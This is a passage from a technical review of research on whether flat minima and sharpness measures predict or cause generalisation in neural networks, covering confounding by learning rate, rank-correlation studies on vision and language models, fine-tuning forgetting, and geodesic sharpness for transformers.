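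- Changing the learning rate or batch size alters the path of training and, with it, the function. In one of Cohen and colleagues' networks, runs with η = 0.02 and η = 0.01 followed the same path until λmax reached 100, where the faster run left it. The slower run stayed on the path until λmax reached 200.
- Adding a sharpness penalty to training, as SAM does, also changes the function, and the penalty may have effects unrelated to flatness.

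The learning rate η affects more than the final value of λmax. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) describes training at the edge of stability as a smooth path with a sharpness penalty that is always active. The oscillations supply this penalty, since λmax drops whenever they grow large. Equivalently, the weights follow the ordinary downhill path but never enter regions where λmax exceeds 2/η. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this smooth path as the formal limit of gradient descent in one mathematical regime. Different learning rates therefore impose different constraints on training, and the resulting solutions can differ in many ways besides sharpness.

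If a sharpness penalty fails to improve generalisation, that result is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can make the training loss harder to minimise, so the experiment may not lower sharpness at all. Ordinary training may already favour flat minima, and adding a penalty might then bring little benefit even if flatness matters. Researchers can't simply switch this tendency off to get a clean comparison.

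A quantity can also predict test error without causing it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the support vector machine, a classifier that answers with the sign of w · x. Its training rule picks the shortest weight vector w for which y(w · x) is at least 1 on every training example, where y = ±1 is the correct label. A valid bound on its test error grows with the length of w, so the length may rank classifiers well if they all follow this rule. But doubling w after training changes none of the classifier's answers, so its test error stays the same. The length can predict test error only when the classifiers follow the training rule, because it then reflects how that rule and the data interact.

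For neural networks, the causal claim therefore has to be that training procedures that lead to flatter minima, by some named measure, thereby find functions with lower test error. One way to test this is to change sharpness by several unrelated methods. If two interventions lower λmax (the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian) equally but only one lowers test error, λmax does not explain the benefit. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, ran tests of this kind and found several ways to lower λmax without improving test accuracy.

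### When pooled data reverse a trend

Most of the evidence is still correlational. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, the share of network pairs in which the sharper network has the higher test error minus the share in which it has the lower. At τ = 0.5, for example, the sharper network has the higher test error in three pairs out of four.

The value of τ depends on which networks one compares. Consider six networks in two groups:

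| Group | Sharpness | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 10%, 11%, 12% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 5%, 6%, 7% |

Within each group, the sharper network always has the higher error, so τ = 1. Pooling the groups gives 15 pairs. The sharper network has the higher error in the six pairs within groups but the lower error in the nine pairs across groups, so the overall τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend inside every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

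It can also make sharpness look harmful when it isn't. If the errors were 7%, 6% and 5% in group A and 12%, 11% and 10% in group B, τ would be −1 within each group but +0.2 overall.

Suppose that group B used data augmentation and group A did not. Augmentation may have both lowered the error and raised the sharpness, in which case the pooled figure would be misleading about the effect of sharpness. Comparing networks within each group is then better, but it doesn't prove causation, because those networks may have different learning rates. *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021) reports a real Simpson's paradox among measures of generalisation and notes that, in general, the statistics alone cannot show which of the two trends is spurious.

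The learning rate can produce such a reversal in practice. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) compares translation quality with measures computed from the weight matrices of 200 Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. When the pool included networks trained with unusually large learning rates, the overall trend was the opposite of the trends within groups. These measures are not sharpness, but any measure can show the same reversal.

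### Jiang and colleagues' search for causal links

Jiang and colleagues designed their study to reduce this problem. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (settings fixed before training): batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay, depth, width and optimiser. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. Repeat runs and networks trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, brought the total above 10,000. They compared more than 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

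They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. If they had trained every network for the same number of epochs instead, some would have fitted the training data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap. They also left out data augmentation, because many networks trained with it could not reach that loss.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* computes the rank correlation τ within groups of three networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, as well as across all the networks pooled together. It averages τ over all the groups for each hyperparameter, then averages the seven results into a score called Ψ. A measure that tracked depth perfectly and was otherwise random would score 0.36 on the pooled τ but only 0.11 on Ψ.

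The paper's best sharpness measures are based on the largest disturbance to the weights, relative to each weight's size, that keeps training error within 10%. The score is the inverse of that disturbance, so a flat network scores low. The table compares the worst-case and average-case versions with other quantities.

| Measure | Pooled τ | Ψ | τ when only learning rate varies | τ when only batch size varies | τ when only dropout varies |
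|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Worst-case sharpness had the highest Ψ of all the measures, slightly above that of the true gap with noise added. This is strong evidence that sharpness predicts generalisation in small image classifiers, but weaker evidence of causation. When only the learning rate varies, τ should be high whether low sharpness causes good generalisation or the learning rate affects both. Ranking the networks by learning rate alone, without looking at their weights, gives a τ of 0.73 on the same groups, close to the 0.76 for sharpness.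 But a pure stand-in for the learning rate would have a Ψ of only about 0.10. Worst-case sharpness also tracked the effects of depth (0.82) and weight decay (0.74), which is harder to explain by a single confounder.

Jiang and colleagues added a test based on conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, the test records which has the higher sharpness and which has the larger generalisation gap. The mutual information, here on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second. The conditional version measures this when some hyperparameters are already known. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which describes a contest in predicting generalisation, gives an example in which two learning rates and two depths divide the networks into four groups, and the test compares only networks in the same group. If the known hyperparameters produce the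 whole correlation between sharpness and the gap, the conditional mutual information is zero.

Worst-case sharpness scored 0.17 for information about the generalisation gap when no hyperparameter was known. Knowing the learning rate lowered this to 0.12, the largest drop for any single hyperparameter. Jiang and colleagues' final score is the lowest value over all choices of up to two hyperparameters, which was 0.054. By comparison, the true gap with noise of 5 points scored 0.050 and a random measure scored almost zero, so sharpness keeps some information, but not much. The test also ignores direction, so a measure built from the largest stretching factors of the weight matrices scored 0.056 even though it ranked the networks backwards, with a pooled τ of −0.58.

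Dziugaite and colleagues object that this test cannot establish a causal link. If it holds only the learning rate and batch size fixed, weight decay can still vary and affect both sharpness and the generalisation gap. Holding all seven hyperparameters fixed would rule this out, but sharpness would then give no information about the gap by construction, even if it did affect the gap.

### Averages can hide failures

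Dziugaite and colleagues also criticise Ψ for averaging over experimental settings. Suppose one measure is wrong in 10% of comparisons in each of 100 settings, while another is always right in 90 settings and always wrong in the other ten. Both have an average error of 10%, so the average hides the difference. The researchers argue that a theory of generalisation should be judged by its worst case, and that the settings where it fails show where to look for its limits.

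Their experiments used 1,000 combinations of learning rate, depth, width, training-set size and data set (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), with ten random seeds each. An environment is a pair of combinations that differ in one hyperparameter, such as a depth of three blocks against four. The sign-error is the share of comparisons in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger generalisation gap, so random guessing would give about 0.5. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in any environment.

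They discarded comparisons in which the difference in test error was too small to distinguish from noise. This left 328 of the 4,000 environments that varied width, since width hardly affected the test error of these networks.

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1, meaning that each was wrong for every seed in at least one environment. Average-case sharpness relative to weight size worked well when depth increased from three blocks to four, but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures when depth changed came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. On SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90% of environments, but none was reliable in all of them.

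This result is weaker evidence against sharpness than it seems. The six flatness measures among the 24 all use random disturbances, so the study did not test worst-case sharpness, which did best in Jiang and colleagues' study. The criterion is also strict, because a measure gets the worst score if it does badly in just one environment among many. And sharpness could affect generalisation even where a measure of it fails. For example, adding a layer might flatten the minimum, which helps, but also make the network overfit for other reasons, which hurts more. The failures do show that none of these measures accounts for generalisation on its own.

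Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, raise a related concern, that a sharpness measure may not reflect how the data affect generalisation. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). A PAC-Bayes measure that combines average-case sharpness with the size of the weights was almost the same on all three, although the test errors clearly differed. It also hardly changed when they corrupted some of the training labels, which makes good generalisation much harder.

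## Does sharpness predict test error for models trained on modern benchmarks?

Most of the positive evidence so far comes from small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 or SVHN. Andriushchenko and colleagues asked whether sharpness still predicts test error for the models people now use. Many of these are transformers, and many are fine-tuned, meaning that they start from pretrained weights and are trained further on a narrower task. The researchers measured sharpness in three pools of models that other groups had trained, then trained 400 small networks themselves to find out why their results differed from earlier ones.

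"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with test error across a whole pool of models, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well. The weak hypothesis can hold where the strong one fails. For example, the five flattest of 50 models might all have low test error, while sharpness and test error are unrelated among the other 45. The correlation across the pool would be small, but a user could still find a good model by picking one of the flattest.

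### How the researchers computed sharpness

The main measure was worst-case adaptive sharpness with the largest-entry norm, which lets each weight move by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. With ρ = 0.002, a weight of 0.5 can move by no more than 0.001. For the three pools, the computation ran as follows:

1. Take 2,048 training examples, without augmentation, and split them into eight batches of 256.
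2. For each batch, start from a random disturbance within the limits and take 20 uphill steps on the loss. Each step changes every weight in proportion to its size, and any weight that leaves its allowed range goes back to the edge.
3. Subtract the undisturbed loss from the highest loss found, and average the result over the eight batches.

The search algorithm, Auto-PGD, halves its step size and returns to the best point so far whenever progress stalls, so the step size doesn't have to be tuned for each model. On CIFAR-10, raising the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no visible difference, and batches of 16 to 128 examples gave the same overall trend. For average-case sharpness, the researchers drew 100 random disturbances per batch. They computed both measures at three radii ρ in each pool, with and without logit normalisation, which removes the effect of confidence.

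They compared only models with the same architecture and training set. This is an easier test of sharpness than the one by Jiang and colleagues, whose networks also differed in depth and width. They computed Kendall's τ between sharpness and test error. Using the generalisation gap instead could have given a different answer for ImageNet models, which often do not fit their training data perfectly, but it changed τ only slightly.

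### Vision transformers trained on ImageNet

The first pool contained 56 vision transformers with the same architecture. Steiner and colleagues had trained them from scratch on ImageNet for 300 epochs, then for another 20,000 steps on the same data. The runs combined seven kinds of augmentation, two strengths of weight decay and two learning rates for the final steps. Half also used dropout and stochastic depth, which randomly skips whole layers during training. Test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so there were large differences for sharpness to predict.

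At ρ = 0.002, the rank correlation (τ) between worst-case adaptive sharpness and test error was 0.08 with logit normalisation and −0.42 without it. A τ of −0.42 means that the flatter model had the higher test error in 71% of pairs. With normalisation, sharpness separated the models into two clusters by whether training had used dropout and stochastic depth, not by test error. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the largest errors, so the weak hypothesis failed too.

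One measure, average-case adaptive sharpness with logit normalisation, did much better. Its τ was between 0.42 and 0.46 at the three radii, which means that it ordered more than 70% of pairs correctly. But its τ was between −0.11 and −0.25 on a closely related pool of 54 models, which had the same architecture and settings but had first trained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection of labelled pictures. In the two pools combined, the models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalised better but had significantly higher worst-case sharpness.

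The correlation also depends on the radius ρ. In the first pool, average-case adaptive sharpness without normalisation had a τ of −0.55 at ρ = 0.05 but 0.13 at ρ = 0.2. Cheng and colleagues also report that the size of the disturbance substantially affects how much sharpness explains, even when sharpness is combined with a measure of the network's complexity. Trying many measures and radii on one pool will probably produce a combination with a good τ, so that τ is weak evidence unless it also holds on models that weren't used to choose the combination.

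### CLIP models on shifted data

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions from a very large and varied collection. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one CLIP vision transformer on ImageNet 71 times, each time with a random learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, augmentation and amount of label smoothing (training towards slightly uncertain labels). Including the original, this gave 72 models.

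On the ordinary ImageNet test images, worst-case adaptive sharpness at ρ = 0.002 had a τ of 0.04 with logit normalisation and 0.20 without. The researchers also used out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets, whose images differ systematically from the training data. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. According to the usual argument, flat minima should have an advantage on these sets because a larger difference between the training and test data should shift the loss curve further.

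Flatter models tended to make more mistakes on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. Without normalisation, τ between sharpness and test error was −0.51, −0.18 and −0.58 respectively, so on ImageNet-A the flatter of two models made more mistakes in 79% of pairs. With normalisation, τ was −0.39, −0.28 and −0.41. Some other sharpness measures were exceptions. For example, normalised average-case sharpness at its largest radius had a τ of 0.26 on ImageNet-R and 0.23 on ImageNet-A.

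### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

Andriushchenko and colleagues randomly picked 50 of the 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had made by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on MNLI. MNLI is a data set of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. The 100 models differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples.

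The models did about equally well on new MNLI pairs but very differently on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that use shortcuts. In one subset, called lexical overlap, the two sentences contain the same words but the first doesn't imply the second, as with "The judge thanked the actor" and "The actor thanked the judge". Error on this subset ranged from 45% to 95% across the models.

At the smallest radius, the τ of worst-case adaptive sharpness was at most 0.04 on MNLI and on all three HANS subsets. With 50 models, a measure unrelated to test error would have a τ between about −0.2 and 0.2 in 95% of cases, so most of the worst-case results are indistinguishable from chance. This pool complements the other two because every run used the same learning rate, which therefore could not be a confounder. With the learning rate fixed, worst-case sharpness had almost no relation to which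 models failed on HANS.

Average-case sharpness was related to test error in the wrong direction, with sharper models tending to have lower error. On lexical overlap, τ reached −0.58 without normalisation, far outside the range of chance, and weakened to −0.16 at the largest radius.

The table gives the lowest and highest τ over the three radii for each measure. A positive value means that flatter models had lower test error.

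| Models and test set | Worst-case, normalised logits | Worst-case, ordinary logits | Average-case, normalised logits | Average-case, ordinary logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 transformers trained on ImageNet, ImageNet test | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.42 to −0.34 | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.55 to 0.13 |
| 54 transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, ImageNet test | −0.49 to −0.45 | −0.13 to −0.10 | −0.25 to −0.11 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
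| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet test | −0.08 to 0.04 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.21 to −0.03 | 0.06 to 0.19 |
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet-A | −0.41 to −0.17 | −0.58 to −0.45 | −0.33 to 0.23 | −0.67 to −0.21 |
| 50 BERT models, MNLI test | −0.09 to 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.04 | −0.37 to 0.01 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| 50 BERT models, HANS lexical overlap | −0.09 | −0.24 to −0.13 | −0.48 to −0.29 | −0.58 to −0.16 |

### The controlled check on CIFAR-10

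Jiang and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues had instead found clear positive correlations. Andriushchenko and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the difference. They had used transformers instead of convolutional networks, their data sets were much larger, and their models had not always reached a minimum, so worst-case sharpness may have reflected the gradient more than the curvature.

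The researchers trained 200 ResNet-18s (18-layer convolutional networks) and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. The learning rate varied a hundredfold. About half the runs used strong augmentation, and about half used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. Some runs used SAM. The researchers computed 12 versions of sharpness at four radii each. The versions differed in whether they took the worst or the average case, how they limited the disturbance to the weights, whether they scaled it by the weights and whether they normalised the logits.

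Among ResNets trained with the same combination of augmentation and mixup, sharpness correlated strongly with test error, but the correlation mostly disappeared when the researchers pooled the four combinations. For worst-case adaptive sharpness at the smallest radius, τ was 0.30 with logit normalisation and −0.36 without it. Across all 12 versions of sharpness and four radii, τ ranged from −0.53 to 0.30. It was always positive for unadjusted sharpness, between 0.14 and 0.30, but negative in 14 of 16 cases for adaptive sharpness without normalisation. Differences in confidence may be one reason, since training on blended labels probably makes a network less confident, and less confident networks look sharper.

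Among the transformers, sharpness did not correlate consistently with test error even within the groups, except for some models trained with augmentation. Across the whole pool, all 48 values of τ were negative, and the lowest was −0.68. Many transformers had the same test error although their sharpness differed by a factor of ten.

The results also gave little support to the weak hypothesis, that the flattest models generalise best. Under two of the 12 definitions of sharpness, measured at particular radii, the flattest ResNets did generalise best, but other ResNets that were almost as flat generalised much worse. The flattest transformer never generalised best.

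Sharpness also failed to predict test error on CIFAR-10 for networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, so neither the size of ImageNet nor the distance from a minimum can be the whole reason for the failure. Architecture matters, because the correlation within groups was strong for ResNets and mostly absent for transformers. The mixture of training methods matters too. Jiang and colleagues trained all their networks without augmentation, so their study is more like one of the four ResNet groups than the full pool, and the strong correlations within those groups are consistent with their result.

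### Why sharpness can track the learning rate instead of test error

Andriushchenko and colleagues propose that sharpness mainly reflects training settings, especially the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues had already shown that larger learning rates keep λmax lower. The CIFAR-10 networks trained with larger learning rates likewise had lower adaptive sharpness, most clearly among networks with the same augmentation and mixup settings. The fine-tuned CLIP models were also flatter after training with larger learning rates.

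Flatter networks tend to have lower test error when the large learning rates that make them flatter also help them generalise. This is often the case for a ResNet trained from scratch. CLIP, however, learned its features from a much larger data set than ImageNet, which makes them more robust to shifted data, and fine-tuning with a large learning rate changes those features. The resulting model is flatter but does worse on drawings and unusual photographs, so the correlation between sharpness and test error becomes negative.

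This reading also makes some of the earlier positive results less impressive. The learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in networks with normalisation layers, weight decay all affect the amount of noise in SGD. Studies of sharpness usually vary several of these settings, but the researchers argue that the results all reflect essentially the same trend, so a measure that works for each setting has not passed several independent tests.

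The pools don't prove this reading, because they only show how settings, sharpness and test error vary together. Wortsman and colleagues chose several settings at random for each CLIP model, so the runs differed in more than learning rate. Flatness might help a little on shifted data while the damage from large learning rates hides the benefit. Similarly, a τ near zero can result from two opposite effects of similar size. In the BERT pool the settings were constant, but changing the seed changes the entire course of training, not just sharpness.

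In these settings, one can't use sharpness to choose between trained models. The pools are enough to show this because prediction doesn't depend on what causes what. Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a mathematical example in which the best definition of sharpness depends on the data.

### The Muon optimiser

If differences in training settings hide the correlation between sharpness and test error, it might reappear among networks trained with the same settings. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison in a study of Muon, a recent optimiser. For each weight matrix, Muon takes a running average of the gradients, adjusts it so that it stretches all directions by roughly the same amount, and uses the result as the update.

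The researchers trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 16 epochs with two versions of Muon, with SGD and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. They tested each optimiser with a constant learning rate and with one that fell steadily during training. For each combination, an automatic search of 128 to 512 trials picked the hyperparameters that gave the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. The researchers then analysed 64 runs with those settings.

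With a constant learning rate, sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap for every optimiser. Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line, was between 0.27 and 0.49 for λmax and between 0.45 and 0.69 for adaptive sharpness. For bell-shaped data, the adaptive sharpness range corresponds to a τ of about 0.30 to 0.48.

The correlation did not appear when the learning rate fell during training, although this schedule gave all four optimisers their best accuracy. The researchers also could not use sharpness to compare optimisers, as the averages for three of them show.

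| Learning rate | Optimiser | Validation accuracy | Generalisation gap | Adaptive sharpness (×10⁻²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Muon (normalised) | 90% | 7 points | 0.82 |
| Constant | SGD | 80% | 7 points | 2.06 |
| Constant | Adam | 87% | 4 points | 1.93 |
| Falling | Muon (normalised) | 94% | 6 points | 0.71 |
| Falling | SGD | 92% | 6 points | 0.32 |
| Falling | Adam | 92% | 7 points | 0.56 |

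With a constant learning rate, Adam had more than twice Muon's adaptive sharpness but a smaller generalisation gap. Muon and SGD had the same gap of 7 points, although SGD made twice as many mistakes on the validation images. When the learning rate fell during training, SGD reached the flattest minima and Muon the sharpest, but Muon was the most accurate.

Čović and colleagues conclude that the link between flatness and generalisation holds for Muon about as well as for SGD and Adam. Their result shows that sharpness can help predict generalisation when the settings are the same, but this may be true only with the constant learning rate. Large steps at the end of training keep the weights bouncing around a minimum, so some runs may stop at a point that is both sharper and less accurate. Consistent with this, the standard deviation of validation accuracy for SGD was 5.7 points with the constant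 learning rate and only 0.2 with the falling one, so the falling rate left little variation for sharpness to predict.

### Sharpness in language models

The evidence from language models is newer and also mixed. For *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They varied the learning rate and batch size for three optimisers, and also the weight decay for one of them, AdamW (a version of Adam). λmax did not reliably predict the gap between test and training loss. With AdamW, the usual choice for language models, the correlation was strongly negative, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps.

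*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) analyses 970 runs that fine-tuned nine open models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on four customer tasks at different learning rates and batch sizes. For each task, an automated judge that the customer had approved scored the outputs. Among runs with the same model, data and training recipe, those with lower validation loss tended to score better. The researchers also measured flatness with the Fisher trace, which is based on the squared length of the gradient on individual examples, but at equal loss it added no reliable information about which model would do better. In a separate comparison, Muon reached flatter minima than AdamW on all four data sets, but the scores were about the same.

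Some evidence does support a link between sharpness and generalisation, mainly for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training small additional matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had hardly studied this correlation for LoRA, and introduces a method for doing so. According to *5% > 100%* (2026), experiments with that method confirmed the link for language models and for models that handle both text and images. O'Neill and colleagues also used LoRA in most of their runs, but they compared runs at equal loss, which removes any correlation that arises only because flatter solutions also have lower loss.

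### What fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning can damage abilities a language model already had, which researchers call forgetting. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each on examples of helpful and harmless conversation, then tested them on six sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning. Among models that had reached the same training loss, those fine-tuned with higher learning rates did worse. This is much like the effect of the learning rate that Andriushchenko and colleagues proposed for CLIP.

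The researchers traced this to what happens in a single step. A larger step lowers the loss by more, but with diminishing returns, while the change in the model's internal representations grows roughly in proportion to the step. Large steps therefore cause more forgetting for the same reduction in loss. Suppose a small step lowers the loss by 1 unit and changes the representations by 1 unit, and a step twice as large lowers the loss by 1.5 and changes them by 2. Lowering the loss by 3 then takes three small steps, which change the representations by 3 in total, or two large steps, which change them by 4.

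So far, this agrees with the CLIP results: a high fine-tuning learning rate harms performance outside the training task. Sharpness has a different role if one measures it *before* fine-tuning, on the loss of the pretrained model. Fine-tuning moves the weights by some amount Δ, and if the pretrained model was near a minimum of its original loss, that loss rises by about

½ ‖Δ‖² × κ,

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of Δ. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use this approximation to explain why a flatter starting model should forget less. The argument is more direct than the one about test error, because here the weights really do move, whereas new test data only change the loss.

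A low learning rate during pretraining should therefore make forgetting worse, because it allows the model to become sharper. Rofin and colleagues looked for this effect in saved versions of published models. Computing λmax for billions of weights requires too much computation, so they added tiny random noise to the weights and measured how much the model's next-word predictions changed. For a model with 14 million weights, this estimate followed λmax closely. In two larger models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, the learning rate was constant for most of pretraining and fell at the end. Their sharpness hardly changed until the learning rate fell, then rose steeply. For SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

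The timing suggests a causal link, but the researchers acknowledge that they "technically cannot claim causality", and their direct test did not reproduce the result. They continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps, once with a constant learning rate and once with a rate that fell to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness developed similarly in both runs and seemed to decrease slightly. They suspect that the test was too short or that the different training text affected the result.

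Experiments that varied the learning rate over the whole of pretraining gave clearer results. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, lowering the learning rate towards the end or keeping it constant. The models with a constant rate were flatter. Their pretraining loss was higher by 0.071 and 0.127, but after fine-tuning they averaged 0.3 and 1.1 points more than the best alternative across three benchmarks. Watts and colleagues likewise found less forgetting in small models trained with higher peak learning rates.

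These experiments are closer to a causal test than comparisons of finished models, but a pretraining schedule changes more than sharpness. Watts and colleagues checked some of the alternative explanations by comparing SAM with AdamW. Their models with 60 million weights forgot less after SAM than after AdamW even at the same pretraining loss, so SAM was not simply acting like a shorter training run. Curvature in the direction of the fine-tuning update was also lower after SAM, although that direction depends on how the model was pretrained. At a billion weights, using SAM late in training reduced forgetting by 22% to 35% on three fine-tuning data sets but not on a fourth, MusicPile, and the researchers don't yet know which properties of the data explain the difference.

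## Do newer sharpness measures restore the correlation?

On large transformers, adaptive sharpness predicted test error poorly and sometimes ranked the models backwards. Supporters of flat minima can blame the measure rather than the idea that flatness helps. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the rescaling of single weights, but if other changes to the weights also leave the outputs unchanged, two versions of the same network can still get different scores. These differences could hide a real link between flatness and generalisation. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) make this argument for transformers and propose a corrected measure. If they are right, the new measure should give a clearly positive correlation on the pools of models where adaptive sharpness failed.

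### Exchanging whole matrices in attention

An attention head decides how strongly each word or image patch draws on the others. Its scores depend on two weight matrices, Q (query) and K (key), but only through the product QKᵀ. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace Q by QA⁻¹ and K by KAᵀ. The product becomes

(QA⁻¹)(KAᵀ)ᵀ = QA⁻¹AKᵀ = QKᵀ,

so the head's output does not change. The same exchange works between the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. Scaling weights one at a time covers only the case where A is diagonal. In the image and text models that da Silva and colleagues tested, A has 64 rows and 64 columns, which gives 4,096 entries to choose. Adaptive sharpness corrects for the 64 on the diagonal.

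For example, let Q and K both be the two-by-two identity matrix, and let A have rows (1, 3) and (0, 1). The exchange turns Q into a matrix with rows (1, −3) and (0, 1), and K into one with rows (1, 0) and (3, 1). Their product is still the identity. Suppose the loss is half the summed squared differences between QKᵀ and the identity, so both pairs are at a minimum. For small ρ, average-case adaptive sharpness is ½ρ² times a sum over all eight weights, where each term is the weight squared times the curvature of the loss with respect to that weight. That sum is 4 for the first pair and 40 for the second, although the two heads compute the same thing.

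### How geodesic sharpness works

Da Silva and colleagues call their measure geodesic sharpness. They compute it as follows:

1. Treat all weight settings that such exchanges connect as a single point.
2. Take a proposed change to the weights and remove the part that only moves between equivalent settings, since that part cannot affect the loss.
3. Measure the length of what remains with a rule that gives the same answer at every equivalent setting. For a change Δ to Q, the squared length is the trace of (QᵀQ)⁻¹ΔᵀΔ, and K contributes a matching term.
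4. Move the weights along a geodesic, which is the equivalent of a straight line in this geometry. For attention layers no exact formula for the path is known, so the researchers take a straight step and add a correction for the path's curvature.
5. Search for the highest loss over all changes of length at most ρ, and subtract the undisturbed loss.

Unlike adaptive sharpness, the rule in step 3 assigns the same length to changes that have the same effect. For example, raising the top-left weight of Q from 1 to 1.1 in the first pair has the same effect as changing the top row from (1, −3) to (1.1, −3.3) in the second pair. The ordinary length of the change is 0.1 in the first pair and 0.32 in the second. Adaptive sharpness, which measures the change relative to each weight, gives 0.1 and 0.14. The rule in step 3 gives 0.1 for both.

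The researchers also test a second rule, which measures how much the change to each matrix alters the product QKᵀ. Weights outside the attention layers keep the scaling of adaptive sharpness. Geodesic sharpness equals adaptive sharpness if the only symmetry is the rescaling of single weights and the path in step 4 is a straight line. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) independently supports the idea of merging equivalent transformers into one point. It shows that the merged space is smooth for typical weights, so lengths and paths are well defined there.

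### Stronger correlations with the wrong sign

Da Silva and colleagues reused two of the model pools where adaptive sharpness had predicted generalisation poorly, the 72 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 35 of the BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI. They also trained 50 simple two-layer networks on artificial regression data. The table gives Kendall's τ between each measure and the generalisation gap. A positive value means flatter models tended to have smaller gaps.

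| Models | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic, length relative to weights | Geodesic, length by change in QKᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 CLIP models, ImageNet | −0.41 | −0.71 | −0.70 |
| 35 BERT models, MNLI | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 50 simple networks, artificial data | −0.68 | −0.83 | −0.86 |

Geodesic sharpness correlates more strongly than adaptive sharpness in all three rows, but in two of them the correlation is negative. Among the CLIP models, τ is −0.71, which means that the flatter of two models had the *larger* gap in about 85% of pairs. The flat-minima hypothesis predicts the opposite, so this result is much stronger evidence against it than a τ of zero would be. The weak correlations that Andriushchenko and colleagues found left open the possibility that a better measure would show the expected trend in this pool, but geodesic sharpness showed the reverse.

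Da Silva and colleagues report that the sign of the correlation is consistent within each task but varies between tasks, and they accept that this limits the measure's use for prediction until someone explains it. To pick the best of 72 new models, a user would first have to test some of them to learn whether to prefer the flattest or the sharpest.

Confidence may explain the negative correlation. Models that fit their training images most closely tend to be the most confident, which makes them look flat. They also tend to have the largest generalisation gaps, because their training error is low. If that happened here, the flattest CLIP models would have the largest gaps regardless of how flatness itself affects generalisation.

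The BERT result has the expected sign and is the best evidence for the reply, because every model in that pool had the same learning rate. The researchers also tested their measure with parts removed. Without the new rule for length, τ fell to −0.15 for one version and 0.01 for the other. With the new rule but a straight path, τ was 0.22 and 0.24. So the correction for matrix exchanges accounts for most of the improvement, as the theory predicts.

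The effect is small, though. The gaps of all 35 models lie between roughly 10 and 11 percentage points, so the models generalise almost equally well to ordinary MNLI sentence pairs. They differed greatly on HANS, which this comparison does not include.

### Rényi sharpness: how uneven is the curvature?

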